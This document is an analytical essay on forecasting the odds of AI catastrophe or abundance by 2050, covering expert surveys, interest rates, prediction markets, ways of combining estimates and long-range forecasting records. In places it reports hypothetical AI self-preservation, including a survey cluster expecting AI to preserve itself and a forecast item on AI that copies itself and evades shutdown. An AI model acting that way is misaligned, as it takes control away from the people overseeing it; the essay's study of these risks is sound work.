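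Experts judged a catastrophe by 2050 five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress leaves people less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before deaths reached 10% of humanity.

The panel thought a smaller disaster quite likely. Experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an event driven by AI will kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion. Superforecasters gave 70%, though they thought the catastrophe less likely than experts did. They are more doubtful that an accident or attack would grow large enough to kill hundreds of millions of people, but they don't seem to trust AI more than the experts do.

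Counting deaths also leaves out political harm. The median expert gave about a 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Most definitions would class the result as middling unless the change were permanent or killed a great many people.

### Growth, health and satisfaction

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the panel's next survey, which covered the benefits of AI. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. If growth climbed steadily from 2% now to 5% in 2050, these economies would become about 2.3 times as large, compared with 1.6 times at a constant 2%. That would pass a threshold of doubling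 but fall far short of a tenfold rise. Even under rapid progress, the median expert gave only a one in ten chance that growth in 2050 would reach 10%.

Poorer countries, where most people live, might gain less from AI. Their economies grew by 4.4% in 2025. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects growth of close to 6% in 2050, about the rate of the 2000s. Some panelists feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off the route poor workers have taken into better jobs.

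All these growth figures assume a particular speed of progress, and people also disagree about how likely that speed is. The Institute separated the two issues in a survey of economists in 2025 and 2026. Participants forecast growth overall and growth assuming rapid progress, and estimated how likely rapid progress was. The Institute invited economists who study AI, growth or technology, along with Nobel laureates and other prominent figures, and also surveyed AI staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public.

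An invented example shows why it helps to have all three answers. One economist expects 7% growth if progress is rapid and 2% otherwise, and gives rapid progress a 50% chance, so her overall forecast is 4.5%. Another expects 6% and 2%, but gives rapid progress only a 10% chance, so his overall forecast is 2.4%. Most of the gap comes from how likely they think rapid progress is, rather than from what they think AI would do to the economy. If he accepted her 50%, his forecast would rise to 4%, closing about three-quarters of the gap.

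The panel also expected large gains in health. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert forecast 1.65 million deaths from them in 2050 if progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. American life expectancy, now 79, would reach 85 by 2100 under slow progress and 95 under rapid progress. A life expectancy of 95 might count as dramatically good, but that forecast is for 2100, not 2050.

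Few panelists expected any of this to make people much more satisfied with their lives. In 2025 people around the world rated their lives at 5.44 out of 10 on average, a score that has barely changed in more than a decade. Most of the median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 to 5.6, whatever the speed of progress, and none was above 6.1. Panelists noted that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had hardly affected the score. Improvements may affect it just as little, so a forecaster who defines a dramatically good world by its average life satisfaction should expect to call 2050 middling even if people are much richer and healthier.

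## Reading probabilities from market prices

Investors who lend money until 2050 can lose far more by being wrong about the future than members of a forecasting panel can, so the terms on which they lend may reveal what they expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates (the returns on loans after inflation) carry information about both extreme futures. People have less reason to save if they expect to die before they can spend the money, or if they expect to be so rich that a little more won't matter. When people save less, borrowers have to offer a higher rate.

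### Impatience, extinction and growth

Suppose someone can spend a dollar today or lend it for a year at a real rate r. Next year's money is worth less to her for three reasons. She is impatient, which lowers its value by a fraction ρ. There is a chance δ that humanity goes extinct first. And if her consumption grows by g, an extra dollar matters less to her by θ × g, where θ is a multiplier for how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Lending and spending are equally attractive when

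(1 + r) × (1 − ρ) × (1 − δ) × (1 − θg) = 1

When all these numbers are small, this is approximately

r ≈ ρ + δ + θg

With impatience of 1%, no risk of extinction, growth of 2% and a multiplier of 1, the real interest rate is 3%. A 20% chance of extinction by 2050, spread evenly over 24 years, is about 0.9% a year and raises the rate to 3.9%. If people instead become sure that growth will rise from 2% to 10%, the rate rises to 11%. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI that goes well as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. Growth that fast would imply a rate above 31%.

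The multiplier is uncertain. Economists usually assume a value between about 0.5 and 5, so the same 8-point rise in growth could add anywhere from 4 to 40 points.

### The evidence on growth and rates

Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked government bonds, whose payments rise with prices, to test the part of the argument about growth. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years. In data from 89 countries, real rates were also higher when professional forecasters expected more growth.

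This is decent evidence for ordinary changes in growth. But the American bond data begin in 1999 and the growth data end in 2022, which leaves only four twenty-year periods to compare, and they overlap almost completely. No country in the sample had expected growth anywhere near 30%. For extinction, the paper relies on research linking people's saving to their own risk of dying. That may understate the effect of extinction risk on saving, since someone who expects to die but thinks her children will survive can still save for them.

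### What rates have done

In the January 2023 forum post that introduced the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong.

By most estimates, the natural rate of interest in the United States has risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020 (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026, *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*). The natural rate is the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. The paper's figures also imply that the yield on ten-year inflation-linked bonds rose by about 1.6 points between January 2020 and September 2025, to a little under 2%.

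Attributing the whole 1-point rise to a new fear of extinction would imply a 21% chance of extinction by 2050. The timing of the rise counts against this explanation. Christensen and Rudebusch found that the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points over the three-day periods around 26 releases of major AI models. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the overall rise, and they call the rest a puzzle.

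In August 2026 real interest rates still looked low even for a fairly modest success. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, compared them with the American productivity boom that began in the mid-1990s, when output per hour grew by 3.6% a year for about eight years, up from 1.7%. He argued that if new technology can produce a lasting boom, real rates are lower than that experience suggests they should be.

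Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked for a reaction over a longer period. They followed US bond yields around 30 model release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. On average, some long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points and stayed lower for about six weeks. To separate impressive releases from disappointing ones, they checked whether the median date for general AI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved earlier after each release. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases where it did, and showed no clear change around the other 13.

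Investors therefore seem to take AI seriously, but under the simple formula, good news about AI progress should raise yields, not lower them. The evidence for the fall is also mixed. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, Andrews and Farboodi find that the overall fall is statistically significant when they use 15 trading days on either side of a release, but not 30.

In their simplest model, the average release lowered either expected growth by about 0.05 points a year or the yearly chance investors gave to an extreme outcome, good or bad, by about 0.1 points. The second figure adds up to 2.9 points over 30 releases. For the chance to fall that far, investors would have needed to start with a yearly chance of at least 2.9%, or about 50% over 24 years. That alone would normally have pushed real rates to around 3%, well above what bonds were paying in late 2022, so a falling fear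 of extinction can't easily be the full explanation.

Andrews and Farboodi call these effects surprisingly large and discuss other explanations. First, AI may enrich shareholders while people who hold safe bonds expect lower wages and save more. Second, wealthy people save a larger share of their income, so an AI boom that made them richer would increase the supply of savings. Third, investors may expect AI to raise tax revenue and make American government debt safer, though the price of insurance against a US default hardly moved around the releases. In all three cases, yields could fall while investors became more confident about growth.

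### Why rates can't tell utopia from doom

The rate rises by 8 points in the first example only if everyone is sure of the boom. Suppose instead that people see a 20% chance of 10% annual growth from now on and an 80% chance of 2% growth. The rate on a 24-year loan then rises by only about 0.8 points, close to the 0.9 points that a 20% chance of extinction would add.

The two effects are similar because people in the boom would be almost ten times as rich by 2050, so with a multiplier of 1, an extra dollar would be worth only about a tenth as much to them. A lender can nearly ignore that future, just as she can ignore the one in which she is dead. An unexplained 0.9 points could therefore mean a 20% chance of extinction, a 24% chance of the boom, or some of each, and at best the rate shows the combined chance of the two.

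The real interest rate gives even less information about a catastrophe with survivors. If half of humanity died and the survivors were half as rich, a lender would have a 50% chance of being alive to collect, but each dollar would be worth twice as much to her if she survived (again with a multiplier of 1). The two effects cancel, so the real rate wouldn't change however likely this catastrophe was. If fewer people died but the survivors were still half as rich, the rate would fall, because safe savings would be especially valuable.

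Share prices may not show whether investors expect a boom or extinction, even though companies could profit only from a boom. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues that if investors expected AGI, interest rates would be high, companies that supply AGI would be valuable and companies that it could replace would be cheap. But Chow and colleagues point out that higher interest rates reduce the present value of future profits, so share prices could fall even if investors expected a boom. Around the releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied, neither the S&P 500 index nor shares in the chipmaker Nvidia moved in a consistent way.

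### Objections to the interest-rate argument

Growth may not make extra money less valuable. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". It can give people more of what they already have, or it can give them new things to buy. If by 2050 people could buy a treatment that added thirty healthy years to their lives, they would have a strong reason to save for it and for a longer retirement. Many descriptions of a dramatically good future include very long healthy lives, so expecting such a future could even lower interest rates.

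Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates. They also accept that the link could break if people cared only about how much they have compared with others, since growth that lifted everyone equally would then not affect rates. They reply that fear of extinction would raise rates in either case, and that growth would still have some effect as long as people care at least partly about how much they have in absolute terms.

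Uncertainty can also push rates down. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to triple her income or halve it. On average she expects to be 75% richer. But with a multiplier of 1, an extra dollar would be worth a third as much to her if her income tripled and twice as much if it halved, which averages about 17% more than today. She should therefore save more. Chow and colleagues include this effect in their fuller formula, so low rates could mean that people expect great change but don't know whether they will gain from it. Andrews and Farboodi found that greater uncertainty explained very little of the fall in yields in their simplest model, though that model leaves out differences between people.

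Other critics doubt that anyone is trading on these beliefs. Chow and colleagues reply that ordinary savers needn't see AI coming as long as investors do. But *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* argues that even shrewd investors have little to gain from betting on early AGI, because the bet ties up their money until they are dead or so rich that the money hardly matters. They would do better to spend more now, and no individual can spend enough to move the world's interest rates. A reader commenting on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, added that nobody pays an analyst to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

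An investor who bets that interest rates will rise can still profit, though, if other investors come to share her view a few years before AGI arrives, while she has time to enjoy the money. This reply is good if opinion changes gradually, but weaker if most investors would change their minds only in the last few months, because she could lose money for years before then.

The reader's example also shows how imprecise the method is. Raising the chance of extinction by 2050 from 1% to 10% adds only about 0.4 percentage points to the real interest rate. That is less than half of the rise since 2020, most of which economists can't explain. Low rates are fairly good evidence that investors as a group aren't confident of a boom or a disaster soon, but we can't use them to tell a 1% chance of extinction from a 10% chance.

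### Prediction markets and Metaculus

Prediction markets give a more direct estimate of an event's probability. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a 30% chance. But if the event is extinction, nobody would be left to collect the dollar. Suppose a trader thinks humanity has a 30% chance of dying out next year, and a contract that pays $1 if humanity survives costs 95 cents. She should still buy it, because she gains 5 cents if humanity survives and couldn't have used the 95 cents if it doesn't. Optimists and pessimists therefore both want to bet on survival, and the price of a contract on extinction tends towards zero whatever they believe.

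Contracts on a dramatically good future have a milder form of the problem. They pay out when everyone has plenty, so people have less reason to buy them, and the price will tend to understate the probability.

Metaculus scores its forecasters with points instead of paying them. This avoids the problem with money, but the site's question on whether humans will go extinct before 2100 still can't be graded properly.

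Metaculus's busiest AI questions are about when advanced AI will arrive, not whether the result will be good. More than 1,900 people have forecast when a single AI system will pass a demanding conversation test, show general robotic skills and do well on a set of knowledge tests. In July 2026, Metaculus's own list of AGI questions put the date at October 2032. On a separate question, the forecast probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040 has been above 95% since autumn 2023.

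Metaculus has also asked whether there will be a "positive transition" to a world with AI far more intelligent than people, but somebody would have to judge afterwards what counts as positive. A question about when world output will first grow by more than 30% in a year is easier to settle and comes closer to measuring material abundance. But only 144 people had answered it by June 2026, and such growth could leave most people no better off.

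### Paying the pessimist in advance

A bet on extinction can work if the pessimist receives the money first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. If AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation. If it has, Yudkowsky will have had the use of the $100 and will repay nothing.

The bet is in effect a 13-year loan from Caplan to Yudkowsky at a real interest rate of about 5.5%. If both men could earn 2% a year elsewhere, Caplan's $100 would have grown to about $129 by 2030. Yudkowsky gains on average if the chance that he has to repay the $200 is below 129/200, or about 65%. For someone who cares only about the money, taking Yudkowsky's side implies believing the chance of doom by 2030 is at least 35%, and taking Caplan's side implies believing it is lower. With so little at stake, both men may have cared more about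 making their views public than about the money.

In larger bets of this kind, the optimist has to trust that the pessimist will be willing and able to pay many years later. He could ask for a house or some shares as security, but then the pessimist couldn't sell them and spend the money before the end, which was the point of being paid first. A pessimist with good credit can also get much the same deal from a bank by taking out a long loan and spending it. If enough people did that, real interest rates would rise, as Chow and colleagues predict.

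Forecasters can also bet on events that would come before a catastrophe and leave people alive to collect, such as an AI system causing $100 billion of damage by 2030. A market can price such an event properly. To turn that price into a probability of extinction, someone still has to estimate how often a disaster of that size would grow into one that kills everyone. A market in that conditional probability would have the same problem as a market in extinction itself, because those who bet correctly on extinction wouldn't be alive to collect.

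## Combining estimates that disagree

Yann LeCun puts the chance of catastrophe from AI below 0.01%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky puts it above 95%. Someone using such estimates to make a decision may want a single figure. They should first check that everyone answered the same question, because no formula can make up for mixing estimates of extinction by 2050 with estimates of loss of control at any date. Even then, they have to choose a rule for combining the answers, and different rules can give very different results.

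### Three rules, one example

Suppose three people put the same risk at 0.1%, 10% and 90%.

| Rule | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 33.4% |
| Median | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.1% |

To find the geometric mean of the odds, she converts the three probabilities to odds of 1 to 999, 1 to 9 and 9 to 1, multiplies them and takes the cube root. The 1/9 and the 9 cancel, leaving 1/999, whose cube root is almost exactly 1/10. Odds of 1 to 10 are a probability of 1/11, or 9.1%.

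A forum comment, *aggregating forecasts*, explains the problem with combining probabilities by taking their geometric mean. If one forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain and another gives 99%, the geometric mean is 89.0%. Their chances of a dry day are 20% and 1%, which have a geometric mean of 4.5%, so the two results add up to only 93.5%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives 95.2% for rain and 4.8% for a dry day, which add up to 100%.

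The arithmetic mean is the right rule if one of the three people is correct and she can't tell which. It then gives the share of such situations that end in catastrophe, as in the earlier example of a risk that is either 1% or 80%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends this rule for someone who knows nothing about a subject and hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another. The arithmetic mean of those estimates is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 3.2%.

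The geometric mean of odds suits people who are judging roughly the same evidence, each with some error, and who are as likely to double the true odds as to halve them. It also has an advantage when new evidence arrives. If everyone considers a test result twice as likely when catastrophe is coming, combining the estimates before people revise them gives the same answer as combining them afterwards. With the arithmetic mean, combining first gives 50% in this case and combining afterwards gives 38%. A defender of the arithmetic mean can reply that the pessimist gave the test result a higher probability than the others did and so has earned more weight. Adjusting the weights by Bayes' theorem does raise the 38% to 50%.

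The geometric mean has a worse problem with extreme answers. If the most optimistic of the three said one in a million instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean would drop from 9.1% to 1%, while the arithmetic mean would hardly move. Including Marc Andreessen's 0% would make the geometric mean zero, whatever everyone else thought. If one engineer gives a bridge a 50% chance of collapsing today and another says one in a million, the geometric mean of odds is about 0.1%. But one of the engineers has made a serious mistake, and a sensible driver would stay off the bridge until she knew which one.

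The median doesn't depend on how far away the extreme answers are. This protects it from anyone who exaggerates to shift the result, but it also discards information. In the example, the median would be 10% even if the pessimist had said 11%.

The geometric mean of odds has tended to do better in comparisons on large sets of settled forecasts, but those forecasts were mostly about near-term events. For decisions about a danger where estimates differ a thousandfold, the arithmetic mean seems safer because it gives more weight to the highest estimates, which may be right.

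### Three outcomes that must add up to 100%

Suppose the same three people also estimate the chances of the other two futures.

| | Dramatically good | Catastrophic | Middling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 60% | 0.1% | 39.9% |
| Moderate | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Pessimist | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Arithmetic mean | 28.3% | 33.4% | 38.3% |
| Median, rescaled | 28.6% | 14.3% | 57.1% |
| Geometric mean, rescaled | 38.9% | 9.6% | 51.5% |

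Only the arithmetic means add up to 100% without rescaling. The three medians (20%, 10% and 39.9%) add up to about 70%, so she has to scale them up, which raises the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 14.3% without any new evidence. The geometric means need rescaling too, and the result depends on the number of categories. With two categories, catastrophe and everything else, the chance of catastrophe is 9.1%. Splitting "everything else" into good and middling futures raises it to 9.6%, although no one's estimate of catastrophe has changed.

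### A median with little agreement behind it

The December 2024 survey of AI researchers had a median of 10% and quartiles of 1% and 25%. If the quartiles had been 9% and 11%, a newcomer who adopted the median would be joining a consensus. But at least a quarter of the researchers gave estimates that were a tenth of hers or less, and another quarter gave estimates at least two and a half times hers.

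Hanania also reproduces a 2022 chart in which experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 range from 0.1% to 100%. The estimates are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no cluster in the middle that a summary figure could describe.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Two estimates of 10% can combine to give almost any probability, depending on what evidence the two people have and what probability they started from. If they reasoned from the same evidence, the combined estimate is still 10%. Suppose instead that their evidence is entirely separate. If both started at 50%, each found evidence that divided the odds by 9, so together it divides them by 81 and the chance falls to 1.2%. If both started at 1%, each found evidence that multiplied the odds by 11, so together it multiplies them by 121 and the chance rises to 55%.

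Estimates of AI risk are probably closer to the shared-evidence case, because people in this field read the same essays and often know one another. Suppose a researcher publishes an estimate of 20%, four colleagues repeat it, and a sixth person independently arrives at 1%. The average of all six is 16.8%. Counting the 20% estimate only once lowers the average to 10.5%.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work behind modern AI, has given two different estimates of the risk from AI. In June 2024 he told METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, that he put the risk above 50% based on his own reasoning. After allowing for colleagues who disagreed, he gave 10–20%, the range that newspapers usually quote.

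Hinton was reasonable to lower his estimate from above 50% to 10–20%, since well-informed people who disagree with him may have noticed something he missed. He should probably use the lower figure for his own decisions. But someone averaging his estimate with those of his colleagues should use the higher one, because the lower one already takes their views into account.

Suppose three colleagues initially estimate a probability at 60%, 10% and 2%, which average 24%. If only the first defers to the others, by moving halfway towards their average, she reports 33% and the group's average falls to 15%. If all three do this, the group's average is 24% again, but their answers range only from 18.5% to 33%, so a reader who saw only those answers would think the group largely agreed.

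International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight in September 2026 that "nobody knows how to estimate" the risk. He added that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". Evan Hubinger had put the same event at over 10% that week, so Hinton may have been endorsing Hubinger's estimate rather than giving his own. Hinton had earlier said on CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Averaging many wild guesses helps only if some are too high and others too low. If the same argument or film has misled everyone, the average will be wrong in the same way.

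### Two ways of seeing AI

If the disagreement came mainly from missing knowledge, better information might remove it, and there would be less need to average the estimates. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this explanation by asking 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics, to rate their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with several technical terms.

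The answers fell into two loose clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The clusters overlap. Although 43% of respondents thought people generally overstate the catastrophic risks, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

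Many respondents didn't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. About 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the argument that almost any goal gives a machine reason to keep itself running. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else.

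Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it, but the evidence is thin. Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were more likely to reject the claim that the risks are overstated, with a correlation of 0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Worry may also lead to familiarity, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the terms. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the survey, and they may account for much of the pattern.

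Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts, including part of Bill Joy's Wired essay and a news article that didn't mention extinction. None of the texts clearly changed respondents' views. This is weak evidence against the idea that experts were sceptical simply because they hadn't heard the arguments, since the reading took only a few minutes and the survey's response rate was about 10%.

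### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tested the same idea much more thoroughly in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31. Participants debated online and in pairs on video calls, and had to summarise each other's views.

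Two groups, one concerned about AI and one sceptical, estimated the chance that by 2100 AI causes human extinction or a collapse that leaves, for instance, fewer than a million people alive for a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate accounted for little of this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the attention that governments and the public were starting to give AI. Both groups could accurately summarise each other's best arguments, so misunderstanding can't explain most of the gap.

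The strict definition of catastrophe explains only part of the disagreement. When the Institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%.

Participants also looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds. The table shows what each group's median estimate would be if a given event happened. The starting medians were 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned group | Sceptics |
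|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% |
| At least three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates | 6% | 0.1% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to controlling AI | 2% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 40% | 0.2% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 28% | 1% |
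| AI causes two disasters with large and rising death tolls | 17% | 1.3% |
| Company investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 10% | 0.05% |

Some of these answers are shaky. The concerned group's 17% for the two disasters came from a question that people spent about an hour on. On a ten-minute version, the group's median was 37%, so even whether the disasters raise or lower the estimate seems to depend on how long people think. Perhaps they first saw the disasters as a sign of danger and later as a reason for governments to act.

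Arithmetic partly explains the sceptics' small movements. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later. If her estimate is 0.1%, she can think there is at most a 10% chance that she will learn something that raises it to 1%. The median sceptic put the chance of the finding about self-copying AI at 1%.

That question still narrowed the gap between the two sides more than any other. If testers haven't found such abilities by the end of 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to about 23%. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, or roughly one percentage point out of 23. Several popular topics, such as faster American growth and compulsory testing of AI models, wouldn't have changed either group's median estimate.

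The two sides agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very poor. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Anyone making estimates for 2050 has to address this disagreement, because 2050 falls between the two dates.

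The two groups also started from different comparisons. Sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group began with the many large animal species that died out after humans arrived. This is the reference class problem again, and no event before 2030 is likely to settle the disagreement. The disagreement also supports using the arithmetic mean here, since the two groups seem to hold rival views of the world rather than slight variations on the same view.

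### Whose judgement should count for more

AI researchers know how the systems work and which obstacles are real, so their views on what machines will be able to do deserve serious weight. But predicting a technology's effects on the world takes different skills from building it. Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's comparison with software developers, who aren't necessarily experts in computer security.

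Superforecasters have turned scattered evidence into accurate probabilities, and most have no career that depends on the answer. But their record is mainly on short-range questions, and some of the sceptics acknowledged the limits of their knowledge. One, asked about the future price of computing power, called the subject "completely outside of my area of expertise".

People who have spent years studying the risk itself have met most of the objections and can say exactly which step they doubt. In most subjects, that would be reason enough to rely on their estimates over other people's. But unlike seismologists, who can check their ideas against earthquakes, specialists in AI catastrophe have mostly had other people's arguments to check against. They may also have chosen the subject because they were already worried.

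Participants gave more weight to the views of people on their own side. Sceptics would raise their estimate tenfold if superforecasters became worried but wouldn't change it if safety researchers became calmer. The concerned group would respond far more to the safety researchers. Each side may have good reasons for this, but an outsider who adopts either side's weights is also choosing that side's conclusion.

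Combining the final medians of 0.12% and 20% shows how much the weights matter.

| Weight | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters on the sceptics | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| Equal | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| Three-quarters on the concerned group | 15.0% | 6.2% |

With equal weights, changing the rule for combining estimates makes a sixfold difference to the result, more than changing the weights does under the arithmetic mean. Anyone who reports a combined figure should therefore state both the rule and the weights they used.

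She can weight the groups differently on each question, relying most on each group where the case for trusting it is strongest. With a chain like Carlsmith's, she could rely mostly on AI researchers for whether such systems are feasible, on safety specialists for how hard they are to control, and on forecasters for how governments would react to early accidents. She would still have to check that the answers are consistent, because the forecasters may be assuming that governments have until 2100 to prepare, while the AI researchers are estimating feasibility by 2035.

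## Checking the track record of long-range forecasts

It would be easier to choose between sceptics and worriers if one side had a better record of forecasting decades ahead. For catastrophes, such a record can hardly exist, because we have only one world to observe. If a forecast of a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2050 is right, the chance that 59 independent worlds would all escape is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.85%. Statisticians usually reject a hypothesis when it gives the observed result less than a 5% chance, so 59 safe worlds would be just enough to reject the forecast as too high. Rejecting a forecast of 1% would take 299 safe worlds.

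A forecaster could instead collect 5% estimates about many different dangers, but those wouldn't be independent either. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, points out that long-range forecasts on separate topics often go wrong for the same reason. The pandemic, for example, probably upset many predictions made in 2015. The AI field provides little evidence here, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists a lack of resolved forecasts among its main weaknesses. The remaining option is to check how well people forecast other long-range questions, then judge how far that skill would carry over.

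### Why most old forecasts can't be graded

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for studies that had graded large sets of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and commissioned a new study. He found it difficult to learn much from any of them. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that makes long-range forecasts about its own work.

Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A computer had beaten the world chess champion by then, but it could do little else, and the forecast gives no way to decide whether it counts. By contrast, a grader can measure the error in a 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000, since the true figure was about 6.1 billion.

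Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were. Someone who is right half the time is well calibrated if she claimed 50% confidence but badly overconfident if she claimed 90%. Most studies had no simple baseline for comparison, so a forecaster could do well by sticking to easy questions. Often nobody had planned to check the answers, so forecasters had little reason to take care. Today's estimates of AI risk do state confidence, as percentages, but many still lack a precise event or a date.

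### Tetlock's experts after 25 years

Muehlhauser thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work came closest to avoiding these problems. Starting in the 1980s, Tetlock asked political experts for probabilities on precisely worded questions, mostly about the next one to five years. The experts struggled to beat people forecasting outside their own fields. On subjects such as changes of leader, they also had trouble beating a simple extrapolation of past frequencies.

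Some reviewers took this to mean that experts do no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) reject that reading in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* and report on a small set of forecasts that ran for much longer. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that borders would change or regions would secede. The outcomes were known by 2022.

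Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast it clearly better than non-specialists did. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. They also beat a rule that always gave the frequency that actually occurred, which was known only in hindsight. On borders, expertise made no difference (the average Brier score was 0.097 for specialists and 0.092 for non-specialists), and errors grew about two and a half times as fast over time as they did for proliferation.

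So some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. But Tetlock had picked subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Forecasters also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so they had to round any probability below 5% to zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. The study therefore can't show whether anyone can tell a 1% risk from a 4% risk, a distinction that estimates of extinction risk usually require.

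It did reveal an error that could affect estimates for 2050. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, it has a 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, chance of happening within 25 years. Most people who gave a risk of at least 10% for the first five years gave lower risks for the longer periods than this formula implies. They may have stayed too close to their first answer, though lower estimates would have been right for anyone who expected the danger to fade.

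The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Period from 1997 | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in the first 25 years, so the specialists have the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. Tetlock and colleagues then recalculated the scores as if a nuclear attack had taken place before 2007. The specialists' score became 0.85 and the others' 0.73, so a single event would have reversed the ranking. Trusting the specialists more because of their record also doesn't help with the longer periods, for which the two groups gave almost the same answers.

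For rare disasters, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a different scoring rule, the logarithmic score. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a probability p scores −ln(p), and lower is better. If a disaster happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 10%, their Brier scores are close, at 0.98 and 0.81, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 2.3. The logarithmic score therefore gives forecasters a much stronger reason not to dismiss a small risk.

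### Five grades for Ray Kurzweil

Kurzweil is unusual among futurists because he has published long lists of predictions with dates. His grade depends heavily on who does the marking.

| Grader | Predictions | Right or nearly right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 made since the 1990s | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 about 2009 | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers | The same 172 | 30% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 about 2019 | 24% |
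| Dan Luu | A list on Wikipedia | 7% |

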